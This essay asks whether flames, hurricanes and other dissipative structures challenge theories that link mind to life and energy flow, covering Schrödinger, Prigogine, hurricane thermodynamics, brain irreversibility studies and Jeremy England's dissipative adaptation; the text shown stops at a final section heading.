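# Flames, hurricanes and other dissipative structures as test cases for thermodynamic criteria of mind

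## What are dissipative structures, and why do flames and hurricanes test theories of mind?

A dissipative structure is an ordered pattern that exists only while energy or matter flows through it. Convection cells in a heated liquid, candle flames and hurricanes are examples, and so are living organisms. The physical chemist Ilya Prigogine coined the term and won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry largely for the theory behind it.

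Dissipative structures interest philosophers of mind because some theories tie mind to life, and life to a flow of energy that keeps an organism from settling into a uniform state where nothing further happens. Flames and hurricanes also have such a flow, but few people think they have minds. Anyone who holds such a theory has to explain what a flame lacks, or accept that it is closer to having a mind than most people think.

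### Equilibrium, entropy and free energy

Physicists sort systems by what crosses their boundaries. An isolated system exchanges nothing with its surroundings, a closed system exchanges energy but not matter, and an open system exchanges both.

In *What is Life?*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1944) described how an isolated system reaches thermodynamic equilibrium. Friction stops the motion, electric and chemical differences level out, the temperature becomes uniform, and from then on no observable events occur. This process can be slow. If a glass of pure water and a glass of sugared water stand together in a sealed case, nothing seems to happen at first, but over the following days the pure water evaporates and condenses on the sugar solution until the first glass is empty.

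Entropy increases as an isolated system approaches equilibrium, where it reaches its maximum. When heat enters a body, the body's entropy rises by the amount of heat divided by the absolute temperature. If 300 joules of heat pass from a body at 600 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin, the hot body loses 0.5 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 1, so the transfer produces 0.5 joules per kelvin. Schrödinger also gave the statistical form, entropy = k log D, where k is Boltzmann's constant and D measures the disorder of the atoms.

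Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. A tub of water at room temperature contains a lot of heat, but no engine in that room can run on it because there is no temperature difference to drive one. Wax and oxygen together do contain free energy, since they can react. Thermodynamic free energy is different from the "variational free energy" in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how organisms persist. Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, which *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* defines as an upper limit on how improbable an organism's sensations are. According to *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, the two differ because the information in thermodynamics is about the system's own microscopic state, while in Friston's theory it is about one system as another represents it.

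An open system need not run down. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, write the change in a system's entropy as a sum of two terms:

dS = d_iS + d_eS

The term d_iS is the entropy produced by processes inside the system, and under the second law of thermodynamics it cannot be negative. The term d_eS is the entropy that enters or leaves with energy and matter, and it can have either sign. For a system to stay as it is, dS must be zero, so the system must export entropy as fast as it produces it. The rate of entropy production is a sum of terms, each a "force" (such as a temperature difference) multiplied by the flow it drives (such as a current of heat).

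Schrödinger applied this accounting to life. An organism constantly produces entropy and would soon reach equilibrium, which is death, if it did not keep getting rid of the surplus. He called this feeding on "negative entropy". After other physicists objected, he conceded in a note to the chapter that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing for them. The same note gives the example of coal, which is in a highly ordered state together with the oxygen needed to burn it. Burning produces a great deal of entropy, which the system gets rid of by giving off heat to its surroundings. Schrödinger added that we give off heat for the same reason, so the same entropy accounting applies to a fire and an animal.

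### Convection cells

Many ordered things, such as a salt crystal in a sealed jar, keep their shape indefinitely without any flow of energy or matter. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' 1977 announcement of Prigogine's prize, *Order from Disorder Led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry*, uses crystals as its example of equilibrium structures, which can exist in isolation, and contrasts them with dissipative structures, which exist only together with their surroundings. The standard example of a dissipative structure is the convection cell.

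*Henri Bénard and pattern-forming instabilities* (Fauve, 2017) describes experiments that the French physicist Henri Bénard published in 1900. He used steam to heat a metal plate to 100 °C under a layer of molten spermaceti, a wax from whales, about a millimetre deep. The layer divided into hexagons whose areas were equal to within 1%. Hot liquid rose in the middle of each hexagon, cooled as it moved outwards along the surface, and sank at the edges. Bénard compared the pattern to a crystal, but unlike a crystal, it disappears when the heating stops.

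The cells appear only above a threshold. Lord Rayleigh worked out the reason in 1916 for a layer in which buoyancy drives the motion. A warm parcel of liquid that happens to drift upwards finds itself among colder, denser liquid, and buoyancy pushes it further up. Viscosity slows it down, and it also loses its warmth to its neighbours. The Rayleigh number compares these effects:

R = g α ΔT d³ / (ν κ)

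Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the liquid's rate of thermal expansion, ΔT is the temperature difference across the layer, d is the layer's depth, ν is the liquid's viscosity divided by its density, and κ is the rate at which heat spreads through the liquid. When R is small, every chance drift dies away and heat conducts through motionless liquid. Above a critical value (about 658 in Rayleigh's idealised case, 1,708 between two rigid plates), some drifts grow until the cells fill the layer.

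Differences in surface tension, rather than buoyancy, drove the flow in Bénard's own experiments. The temperature difference in them was orders of magnitude below Rayleigh's threshold. When Block repeated the experiments in 1956, he found that a film one molecule thick on the liquid's surface suppressed the convection. He also found that convection continued even when the lower side was cooler. The general account still holds, because in both cases a uniform layer becomes unstable beyond a threshold and small disturbances grow into a pattern.

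Prigogine called this "order through fluctuation". *Dissipative Learning* (2026) sums up his theory in four conditions. The system must be open; a continuing flow must keep it far from equilibrium, the uniform state; it must be nonlinear, so that feedback can amplify fluctuations; and it must export entropy. None of these conditions requires the system to be alive. Kondepudi and colleagues add that dissipative structures restore themselves after a disturbance because the processes that formed them are still running. They regard organisms as a subset of these structures.

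A convection cell is still a rather weak comparison for an organism, because the experimenter supplies the temperature difference and the dish supplies the edges. But the activity of a flame or a hurricane helps to bring in the energy it runs on.

### How a candle flame keeps going

The philosopher Mark Bickhard uses the candle flame as his example of a self-maintaining process. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* (Lundh, 2025), a review of Bickhard's book of that name, outlines how the flame maintains itself. The flame lasts only while its temperature stays above the combustion threshold, the temperature at which the fuel burns, and its own heat keeps it there.

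Heat from the flame melts the wax at the top of the candle. The liquid wax climbs the wick, as water climbs a paper towel, and near the top the heat turns it into vapour, which burns. Burning releases more heat, some of which melts and vaporises more wax. The hot gas rises, carrying away carbon dioxide and water vapour, and fresh air flows in from below, bringing oxygen.

The flame needs the match only once. After that, each step supplies the conditions for another, and the flame keeps its shape while the material in it is constantly replaced. A draught can bend the flame, and it will straighten again. A stronger draught cools it below the threshold for burning, and the whole cycle stops because there is no longer enough heat to vaporise the wax that fuels it. Smothering the flame or letting the wax run out also stops the cycle.

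### How a hurricane keeps going

A hurricane is a tropical cyclone with sustained winds of about 33 metres per second or more. It gets its energy from the difference between the humidity of the air just above a tropical sea and the higher humidity that air would have at equilibrium with the water. Emanuel (2006), in *Hurricanes*, traces this difference to the greenhouse effect. The tropical ocean takes in more radiation than it can radiate away, so it has to lose the rest directly to the atmosphere, mostly by evaporation. Because water evaporates quickly only into fairly dry air, the air just above the sea stays well below its equilibrium humidity.

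Wind over the warm sea speeds up evaporation, and the vapour carries heat with it. As the air spirals in towards the storm's centre, it rotates faster, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. Between 5 and 100 kilometres from the centre, it turns upwards into the eyewall, a ring of tall thunderclouds. There it expands and cools, and the vapour condenses, releasing the heat that evaporated the water. The warmed air rises faster. Popular Science's *The anatomy of a hurricane, from its eye to its swirling winds* describes the rest of the loop: stronger thunderstorms draw up more air, surface pressure drops, the wind strengthens, and more water evaporates. Emanuel (1991) identified the link between wind speed and heat from the sea as the main feedback that lets hurricanes develop.

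The loop does not run away, because friction grows faster than the supply of heat. Leaving out constant factors, Emanuel's 2006 article puts the heat from the sea at vE, where v is the wind speed and E measures how far sea and air are from equilibrium. Friction turns the energy of the wind back into heat at a rate of v³, and this heat also goes into the storm. If T_s is the temperature of the sea and T_o that of the air flowing out at the top, both in kelvin, an ideal heat engine converts a fraction (T_s − T_o)/T_s of its heat into motion. In a steady storm the motion gained must equal the motion lost:

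v³ = ((T_s − T_o)/T_s) × (vE + v³)

Solving for the wind speed gives

v² = ((T_s − T_o)/T_o) × E

If sea and air were in equilibrium, E and the wind speed would both be zero. The formula gives a good upper limit for real storms. Most fall short of it, partly because a hurricane's own winds stir cold water up to the surface, which weakens the supply of heat.

Emanuel (2003) points out in *Tropical Cyclones* that, unlike textbook engines, which do work on something outside themselves, a hurricane puts almost all its work into its own turbulence near the sea surface. There the work becomes heat again, and part of that heat re-enters the cycle. Later, high in the atmosphere and far from the centre, the air radiates heat to space, along with the entropy it gained at the surface.

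Like a candle, a hurricane needs something to start it. A convection cell above its threshold can grow from the slightest disturbance, but the tropical atmosphere is usually below the threshold at which cyclones would form this way. They develop only from existing disturbances, often a wave of low pressure moving west from Africa. *How do hurricanes form?*, a page by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, lists the other conditions: water of at least 26.5 °C to a depth of 50 metres, thunderstorms, and winds that change little with height. Even when all of these are present, a hurricane often doesn't form.

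The storm dies within days over land. Landsea and Aberson, in *Doesn't the friction over land kill tropical cyclones?*, attribute this mainly to the loss of heat and moisture from the sea, though many people assume the cause is friction with trees and buildings. Hurricane Andrew provided a natural test in 1992 when it crossed the swamps of southern Florida, where the ground was wet but could not supply heat as the ocean does. Its peak winds fell by about a third, and the pressure in its eye rose by 19 millibars.

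### The argument under test

With the physics in place, the difficulty for theories that tie mind to energy flow can be set out in four lines:

1. Mind depends on life: the organisation that makes something alive is also what gives it a mind.
2. Life consists in keeping far from equilibrium by means of a flow of energy.
3. Flames and hurricanes keep far from equilibrium by means of a flow of energy.
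4. Therefore flames and hurricanes have minds, or come close to having them.

Premise 1 has to mean that life is enough for mind, at least of a minimal kind. If it meant only that there is no mind without life, nothing would follow about flames. Some philosophers hold the stronger view, which is called life-mind continuity. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, states it as "Living is cognition", a proposition that goes back to the biologist Humberto Maturana. Thompson also gives a milder formulation, in which the organisation of mind is an enriched version of the organisation of life. This would support only the second half of the conclusion, that a flame has some of the ingredients of mind. According to *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, Friston's theory also starts from continuity between life and mind.

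Premise 2 simplifies Schrödinger, arguably unfairly. He did write that a piece of matter counts as alive when it goes on "doing something" for much longer than we would expect of inanimate matter. But he deliberately left everything known about chromosomes and inheritance out of his entropy argument, and elsewhere in the same chapter he described life as resting partly on "existing order that is kept up". A flame has nothing like a chromosome. The premise is still worth testing in its bare form because some writers have gone further and tied the mind directly to thermodynamics. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) attributes to Schrödinger the view that drawing negative entropy from the environment requires learning and generates consciousness. It also describes Kirkaldy's 1965 proposal that consciousness arises when the brain departs from a steady state.

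Premise 3 is the hardest to dispute. *Dissipative Learning* lists hurricanes and living organisms in the same table, with ocean heat in place of food. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) reports an argument by the researcher Virgo that a hurricane shares with organisms some properties that many other dissipative structures lack.

The three possible replies are to accept the conclusion, give up the link between energy flow and mind, or add conditions that flames and hurricanes do not meet.

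Accepting the conclusion is less strange if mind comes in degrees. Kondepudi and colleagues think there is likely a continuum from non-living to living dissipative structures, and someone who believed in life-mind continuity could extend the idea to mind. But we would then learn very little from calling something a mind, because whatever a brain and a candle flame have in common is not what people want explained when they ask how brains think.

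Giving up the link between life and mind removes the problem. If mind depends on, say, how a system handles information and not on whether it is alive, then metabolism only supplies energy, and a flame is no more puzzling than a battery. Thompson regards this separation of mind from life as the prevailing assumption in physicalist philosophy of mind, and as a mistake inherited from Descartes. His case for continuity rests on examples such as bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sucrose is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it, so a simple kind of value begins with life. Those who give up the link need another account of how anything comes to matter to a system.

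Most defenders of continuity keep premise 1 and replace premise 2 with a more demanding account of life. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* treats it as widely agreed that being a dissipative structure is not enough for life, and calls candle flames and vortices "clearly inert". Thompson requires a boundary and a network of chemical reactions that regenerates both itself and that boundary. Bickhard requires the ability to switch between ways of staying in existence. Any such condition has to exclude flames and hurricanes, and there has to be some reason, apart from the wish to exclude them, why it should matter for mind.

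### Life, agency and consciousness

In the argument, "mind" covers more than one property. Whether a system is alive depends on its organisation. It is an agent, or cognises, if it acts for ends of its own and responds to its surroundings as good or bad for it. It is conscious if it feels like anything to be that system. A hurricane might have one of these properties and lack the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether bacteria have cognition. Margaret Boden accepts that bacteria are alive and adapted to their surroundings, but would reserve the word "cognition" for something stricter. Thompson replies that adaptation is only the background condition of an organism's survival, and that sense-making sustains that survival. Sense-making is his term for the way an organism relates to its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation, and he counts this as cognition in a minimal sense.

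He does not count it as consciousness, for three reasons. Being conscious of something seems to require the ability to form intentions about it, and there is no reason to think a single cell can. A first-person point of view probably needs a nervous system. And much of the regulation that keeps conscious animals alive is itself unconscious, which is hard to make sense of if every cell is already conscious. The biologist Lynn Margulis took the opposite view and wrote of "microbial consciousness". The philosopher Hans Jonas asked where else the beginning of "inwardness" could be placed but at the beginning of life. By "inwardness" he meant an organism's awareness, however faint, of its interest in its own continuation.

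The consequences of calling a flame alive therefore depend on whose version of premise 1 we accept. On Boden's view, calling the flame alive would settle nothing about whether it has a mind. On Thompson's, the flame would be a cognitive system without feelings, and on Jonas's, it would have an inner life.

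## Does dissipating more energy bring matter closer to mind?

The argument from energy flow requires only that a system dissipate free energy, which flames and hurricanes both do. A defender of the link between dissipation and mind might reply that the amount matters. Another possibility comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who argues that matter tends to drift into arrangements whose formation absorbed and dissipated a lot of energy. If he is right, dissipation might push matter towards life, and perhaps towards mind, even if a flame is still far from either.

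### Power in total and per kilogram

A candle burns roughly 6 grams of wax an hour. Each gram releases about 43 kilojoules, so the flame gives off about 72 watts. An adult at rest who uses 1,650 kilocalories a day gives off nearly the same, 80 watts. The brain uses about a fifth of this, or 16 watts.

We can estimate a hurricane's heat release from its rainfall. An average tropical cyclone drops about 1.5 centimetres of rain a day within a radius of 665 kilometres, or 21 billion tonnes of water. Each kilogram of vapour releases 2.5 megajoules when it condenses, so the storm releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts of latent heat.

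Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about one ten-thousandth of the hurricane's output.

Totals favour big things, so it may be fairer to divide by mass. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calls the result "energy rate density" and proposes it as a measure of complexity for everything from galaxies to societies. At first the numbers look promising. The Sun manages about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, animals around 2, and human brains more than 10. But Chaisson's measure gives strange results for the systems compared here:

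| System | Power | Mass counted | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | 72 W | 0.5 milligrams of hot gas | about 140 million |
| AI chip (H100) | 700 W | 1.5 grams of silicon | about 470,000 |
| Human brain | 16 W | 1.4 kg | 11 |
| Adult at rest | 80 W | 70 kg | 1.1 |
| Hurricane | 6 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ kg of air | 0.04 |
| All data centres | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ W | no good estimate | – |

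The hurricane has the highest total power and the brain the lowest, just below the candle. Per kilogram, the flame dissipates more than ten million times as much power as the brain, and the hurricane ranks last. The masses are rough, and some depend on where we draw the edge of the system. If we count a whole 100-gram candle instead of only the burning gas, its power falls to 720 watts per kilogram, still about 65 times that of the brain. A chip counted with 2 kilograms of circuit board and heat sink dissipates 350 watts per kilogram.

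The ranking also fails within a single body, which answers the objection that living tissue can't fairly be compared with burning gas. The heart and kidneys each use about 21 watts per kilogram at rest, nearly twice as much as the brain, yet nobody attributes thought to the kidneys. This does not refute Chaisson, who offers his measure for complexity and not for mind, but it does rule out the simple idea that more power, or more concentrated power, means more mind.

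### Irreversibility in brain activity

Neuroscientists have also looked for dissipation in the patterns of brain activity, rather than in the brain's total power. They start from a property of equilibrium called detailed balance, which means that every change happens as often as its reverse. Suppose a researcher sorts brain scans into three patterns, A, B and C. If the brain goes from A to B as often as from B to A, and likewise for the other pairs, a film of the sequence looks the same played backwards. If the brain tends to cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the reversed film shows the cycle running the other way.

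The size of the imbalance gives a kind of entropy production:

σ = Σ P_ij log₂(P_ij / P_ji)

P_ij is the share of all transitions that go from pattern i to pattern j, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. σ is zero if half the transitions go round one way and half the other, and about 0.12 bits per transition if the split is 60% to 40%.

Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, applied this approach to scans of the whole brain. The brain nearly obeyed detailed balance at rest but broke it strongly when people performed demanding physical or mental tasks. A model of on-off units reproduced this large-scale effect when pairs of units influenced each other unequally, as neurons do. The team concluded that violations of detailed balance are vital for cognition.

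Sanz Perl and colleagues extended the idea to sleep and anaesthesia in *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (2021). They used electrical recordings from the brains of monkeys that were asleep or under one of several anaesthetics, and brain scans of people in deep sleep or under the anaesthetic propofol. In every state of reduced consciousness, brain activity was closer to equilibrium than in wakefulness.

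These findings about brains may help doctors judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, but they do not give us a test that we could apply to a flame. The researchers' measure describes the order in which large-scale patterns follow one another, and it captures almost none of the brain's physical dissipation. At body temperature, one bit of entropy production corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain's 16 watts therefore amount to some 5 × 10²¹ bits a second, while scans reveal at most a few bits per transition. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, notes that irreversibility measured at such a coarse level often underestimates true dissipation by many orders of magnitude.

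The two kinds of dissipation, total energy use and irreversibility, also need not change together. A demanding task raises the brain's total energy use by only a few per cent over rest, but Lynn and colleagues found a large change in irreversibility. During a convulsive seizure the brain's energy use rises sharply, yet the person is unconscious. Someone lying quietly in a scanner with their mind wandering is conscious, even though their brain activity nearly obeys detailed balance.

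Irreversibility is easy to find outside brains. Anyone can tell, for example, when a film of a burning candle is running backwards. The studies of irreversibility in brains compare a brain with itself in different states, where most other things stay the same. They give no evidence that the same amount of irreversibility would mean the same thing in a storm.

### Thagard on energy and the material of minds

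The philosopher Paul Thagard makes a different argument from energy in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). He argues against substrate independence, the thesis that thinking depends on how a system processes information and not on what the system is made of. Thagard replies that real information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material. His evidence comes from ecology, neuroscience and computing, including chips that imitate neurons. An animal whose brain needed ten times as much food might well have starved before reproducing.

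The argument works against anyone who infers from an abstract description of a mind that we could build it out of anything. Energy use and speed affect which minds can exist. But a defender of substrate independence can accept this and say that a mind that uses a lot of energy is still a mind, just as a program does the same calculation on an efficient chip and on an inefficient one. The argument also does not favour systems that dissipate more. If anything, it favours brains because they achieve so much with so little energy, and high power consumption would then be a handicap. Thagard gives a reason to study the energy needs of thinking systems, but no threshold of energy flow at which thinking begins.

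### England's inequality

England's theory is about how dissipation affects what happens to matter over time, rather than how much energy a system uses. It starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. If you filmed every particle in a system while it gave off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then under fairly general conditions the events in the film would be e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same events in reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off 10 kT of heat is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

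Nobody can film every particle in a bacterium, so England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the result to states that an observer can recognise. State I might be "one healthy bacterium in a broth" and state II "two healthy bacteria in a broth". An enormous number of microscopic arrangements fit each description. If we average over them, we get

⟨Q⟩/kT + ΔS_int ≥ ln [π(I→II) / π(II→I)]

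⟨Q⟩, on the left, is the average heat released as the system goes from I to II, and ΔS_int is the change in its internal entropy, measured in units of k. Together they make up the total entropy production. On the right, π(I→II) is the probability of going from I to II in a given time, and π(II→I) is the probability of then returning in the same time. The inequality therefore sets a minimum entropy production for any change that is hard to undo. If I and II both cover every possible arrangement, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality becomes the second law of thermodynamics.

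Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation using deterministic instead of random dynamics, and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. The general inequality is little disputed. It applies to computers and molecular motors as well as bacteria, and there is no reason to exempt a flame. A flame replicates when one candle lights another, and the burnt wax is extremely unlikely to re-form.

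### Heat and self-replication

Living things make copies of themselves, and England used the inequality to work out what this must cost. If each replicator makes copies at a rate g and falls back into its ingredients at a rate δ, the inequality becomes

q/kT + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ)

where q is the heat given off in making one copy and Δs_int is the accompanying change in internal entropy. The equation suggests that a replicator can pay for faster growth by giving off more heat. It also suggests that durability is expensive, since a smaller δ makes the right-hand side larger.

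England calculated the minimum energy that an RNA molecule must release when it copies itself by joining two pieces together. Its population doubles in about an hour, and the bond joining the pieces has a half-life of about four years in water. These figures give a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. The corresponding bond in DNA lasts some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. This is more than the reaction releases, so DNA could not copy itself by the same reaction at the same speed. England suggested that RNA's fragility might have been an advantage before life began.

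England's best-known calculation concerns the bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. To find the least heat that division could release, he needed the probability that a new cell turns back into the food it was made from. No one has ever seen this happen, so he used an event he took to be more likely, in which water breaks all the cell's peptide bonds, the links that hold its proteins together. The cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would last around 600 years on its own. This gave a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond, while the measured output is 220 kT. He concluded that the bacterium gives off less than six times as much heat as it must. In a preprint of the article (England 2012), he had put the figure at less than three times, using a cruder model of how the cell falls apart.

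MIT News reported that replication in *E. coli* is "nearly as efficient as possible". England's own article is more careful, noting that thermodynamics might allow the bacterium to grow dramatically faster without giving off any more heat. The speed of particular reactions, it adds, probably limits growth much more than thermodynamics does.

In the equation for replicators, England treats δ, the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from, as fixed for each individual. Kolchinsky raises a deeper problem by showing that no replicator can have both a fixed rate of copying and a fixed rate of turning back. For example, a molecule X might copy itself by converting an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X, and might also turn back into A without help. Both processes convert between A and X, so the same difference in free energy governs both. Copying is therefore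 favoured over its reverse exactly as much as the spontaneous change from A to X is favoured over the change from X to A. If most copies disappear by turning back on their own, most new ones must also form on their own, so X is hardly a replicator.

Real replicators usually decay into something other than their ingredients. RNA breaks down in water into pieces that differ from the ones it was built from, and a dead bacterium does not become sugar and oxygen. England knew this and used the decay rate in place of δ, assuming that the reversal of replication is always slower than ordinary decay. But the two processes are independent. When pyrophosphate, a by-product of RNA copying, is plentiful, experimenters have seen copying reverse at about one RNA unit per minute, while ordinary decay takes about four years per unit.

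For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky put the observed death rate into the inequality in place of England's estimate. About one cell in 2,000 dies per generation, which gives a minimum dissipation of 7.6 kT for making a whole bacterium. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, releases more than that, around 20 kT. The cell dissipates about 3.3 × 10¹¹ kT, more than forty billion times the minimum. The inequality holds for the bacterium, but we can learn practically nothing from it about how fast bacteria grow or how long they live.

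This calculation therefore gives little support to the idea that life must dissipate heavily because it replicates. England's later, more ambitious idea does not depend on replication, so Kolchinsky's objection does not apply to it.

### How a drive can select arrangements

The later idea concerns matter that some outside source keeps pushing on, such as particles in an oscillating electric field. Physicists call the source a drive. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two outcomes, II or III, a system is more likely to reach from the same starting point. With some approximations, they obtained

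ln [π(I→II) / π(I→III)] = Δln Ω + Δln π_rev + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disorderly outcomes have an advantage. π_rev is the probability of returning to the start by the likely routes. It depends on the energy barriers in between, since a low barrier makes travel easy in both directions. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way to the outcome, in units of kT, and Φ grows with how much that heat varies between routes.

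If two outcomes are equally disorderly and equally easy to return from, the one with the larger value of Ψ − Φ is more likely, so the system tends to end up where it has reliably dissipated more heat on the way. It can dissipate heat by falling to a lower energy, as a ball does when it rolls downhill and comes to rest. A driven system can also absorb work from the drive and release it as heat.

How much work a group of particles absorbs from a vibration depends on how the particles are arranged. They absorb a lot of energy when the vibration matches one of the arrangement's natural frequencies, just as a child on a swing gains height if we push in time with the swing, and hardly any if we push at random. Different arrangements have different natural frequencies, so the same vibration does much more work on some than on others.

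Perunov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a single particle. It starts in the middle of a row of three hollows, all at the same height, with a barrier of 10 kT between neighbouring hollows. Random knocks from the surroundings occasionally carry it over a barrier. Each attempt succeeds with a probability proportional to e^(−barrier/kT), or about 1 in 22,000, which is the same on both sides.

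Suppose a drive now raises and lowers the left-hand hollow and the barrier beside it together, by 5 kT each way. At the low point, the left-hand barrier is only 5 kT high from the middle, and about 1 attempt in 150 to cross it succeeds. Averaged over a full cycle, the particle crosses to the left about 27 times as often as to the right. Coming back from the left is no easier than before, because the hollow moves with the barrier and a particle inside it must always climb 10 kT to get out.

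Most crossings to the left happen near the low point of the cycle. The particle then drops into a hollow 5 kT below the middle one and gives off that energy as heat. The drive supplies the work when it later lifts the hollow again. The particle cannot use the heat to get back because it has spread into the surroundings. This is why dissipation and a lasting change of position occur together in the example.

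The same article shows why the heat has to be reliable. A drive can keep pushing a particle through the same places, which gives off heat without taking the particle anywhere new. Φ then rises along with Ψ and cancels it out, so the theory does not predict that driven matter will simply dissipate as much as possible.

In 2015 England set out the idea as a general mechanism called "dissipative adaptation". A group of jostling particles occasionally takes a shape that absorbs energy well, which lets it cross a barrier it normally could not. Once it has lost that energy as heat, it is unlikely to cross back. These changes build up until the group has a shape that looks tailored to whatever is driving it. England called the general claim a speculative hypothesis that would need testing in particular systems. The argument's weak point is the condition that the outcomes be equally easy to return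 from. England expects, but has not proved, that a large collection of particles has a great many outcomes that meet this condition.

England also pointed to earlier experiments by other groups. In 2010, Carnall and colleagues shook a solution of small ring-shaped molecules for days. The rings stacked into fibres that grew at the ends, and the shaking broke the fibres, which gave them more ends to grow from. In a 2013 experiment, silver particles in a laser beam gathered into clumps whose shape depended on the frequency and polarisation of the light. The clumps absorbed light at wavelengths closer to the laser's than separate particles did. England described this as tentative support, since neither group had set out to test his theory.

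### Simulations and robots

Two computer simulations from July 2017 were the first direct tests, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017). In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated randomly jostling particles that can form and break bonds while a force pushes on them at a regular frequency. Each set of bonds gives the group different natural frequencies. Over time the particles settled into sets of bonds that resonated with the force. Kachman and colleagues found that the extra work these structures absorbed was key to keeping them stable.

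*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) also describes a case in which absorbing more work allowed the same simulated system to change irreversibly, but into states that were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones. This fits England's equation, which concerns the heat given off on the way to a state, not after the system reaches it. England acknowledged this in 2015 with the example of a goblet. A sound at the right pitch can make the goblet vibrate strongly, but the most likely result may be a pile of broken glass.

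Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks*, simulated a mixture of chemicals with randomly chosen reactions. The mixture contained 25 chemicals, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Did life originate ‘naturally’ or are we a cosmic mistake?* (2017). An outside source of energy could push the reactions strongly, but only at certain rare combinations of concentrations. In the long run, the simulated mixtures were biased towards states where this push was at an extreme, although one would expect a random mixture to miss the rare combinations nearly always.

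The simulation shows that fine-tuning to an energy source can occur without natural selection, because nothing in the mixture reproduces. Horowitz and England chose a setting in which strong forcing existed but was hard to find, and it is less clear how often real chemistry offers such conditions.

Chvykov and colleagues, including England, took a somewhat different line in *Low rattling* (2021). They defined "rattling" as a measure of how violently and randomly a system moves when the drive acts on it in a given arrangement. A system gets shaken out of arrangements with high rattling and stays longer in those with low rattling. If the system's motion is complicated enough to look random, the probability of finding it in an arrangement should fall off roughly as

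p ∝ e^(−γR)

where R is the rattling of the arrangement and γ is a constant close to 1. The formula resembles the rule for systems at equilibrium, which are less likely to be in arrangements with high energy.

The team tested it with small robots that each had two flapping arms and could not travel on their own. Three of them inside a ring pushed one another around. When their arms flapped in a repeating pattern, the robots spent much of their time in a few orderly "dances", which were the arrangements with low rattling. When the researchers made the flapping more random, the dances disappeared.

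The theory is probably most useful when stated in terms of rattling, which researchers can measure and use to predict what a collection of machines will do. This version also moves away from the idea that dissipation is what matters. The robots keep flapping and draining their batteries in both the dances and the disorderly phases. The dances last because their motion is regular and seldom knocks the robots into a new arrangement.

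### No general law of maximum or minimum dissipation

Readers sometimes take England's theory as a version of an older idea, that nature always dissipates energy as fast as it can. One well-known principle about entropy production describes a maximum, and another describes a minimum. Prigogine proved that a system close to equilibrium, where each flow is proportional to the force that drives it, settles into the steady state with the lowest possible rate of entropy production. He hoped this would help explain biological order, but cells, flames and hurricanes are usually too far from equilibrium for the proof to apply.

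According to the principle of maximum entropy production, systems away from equilibrium tend towards the states that produce entropy fastest. Kondepudi and colleagues report that the principle works for many systems, including some they have studied, but give a counterexample. A resistor under a constant voltage produces entropy at a rate of VI/T, where V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. As the resistor warms up, T rises and its resistance increases, which lowers I, so the rate of entropy production falls.

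Even the same kind of convection cells can raise or lower entropy production, depending on how we set up the experiment. Suppose we hold the top of a layer of liquid at 300 kelvin and the bottom at 310, and 1 watt of heat flows through by conduction. The layer produces entropy at a rate of 0.11 milliwatts per kelvin. If convection starts and doubles the heat flow, entropy production doubles too. Now suppose we fix the heater at 1 watt instead of fixing the bottom temperature. Convection then carries the same heat with a smaller temperature difference, say 5 kelvin, and entropy production falls by half.

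Baiesi and Maes (2018) make the corresponding point about biology in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*. They find that, under some conditions, more dissipation impairs molecular motors, the cycles that keep time in cells, and the way senses adjust to a constant stimulus. This is possible because dissipation determines how much likelier a step is to go forwards than backwards, but not how often steps happen. A motor can therefore take nearly all its steps in the right direction and still move too rarely to be of much use.

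*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* finds a similar gap in England's argument. Dissipation makes a path more likely than the same path in reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point. The formula of Perunov and colleagues accounts for this with the other terms, for disorder and ease of return. When those terms differ between two outcomes, they can easily outweigh the heat. Some theorists of self-production go further and argue that organisms restrain dissipation rather than promote it.

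### Does the drive's "adaptation" serve the system?

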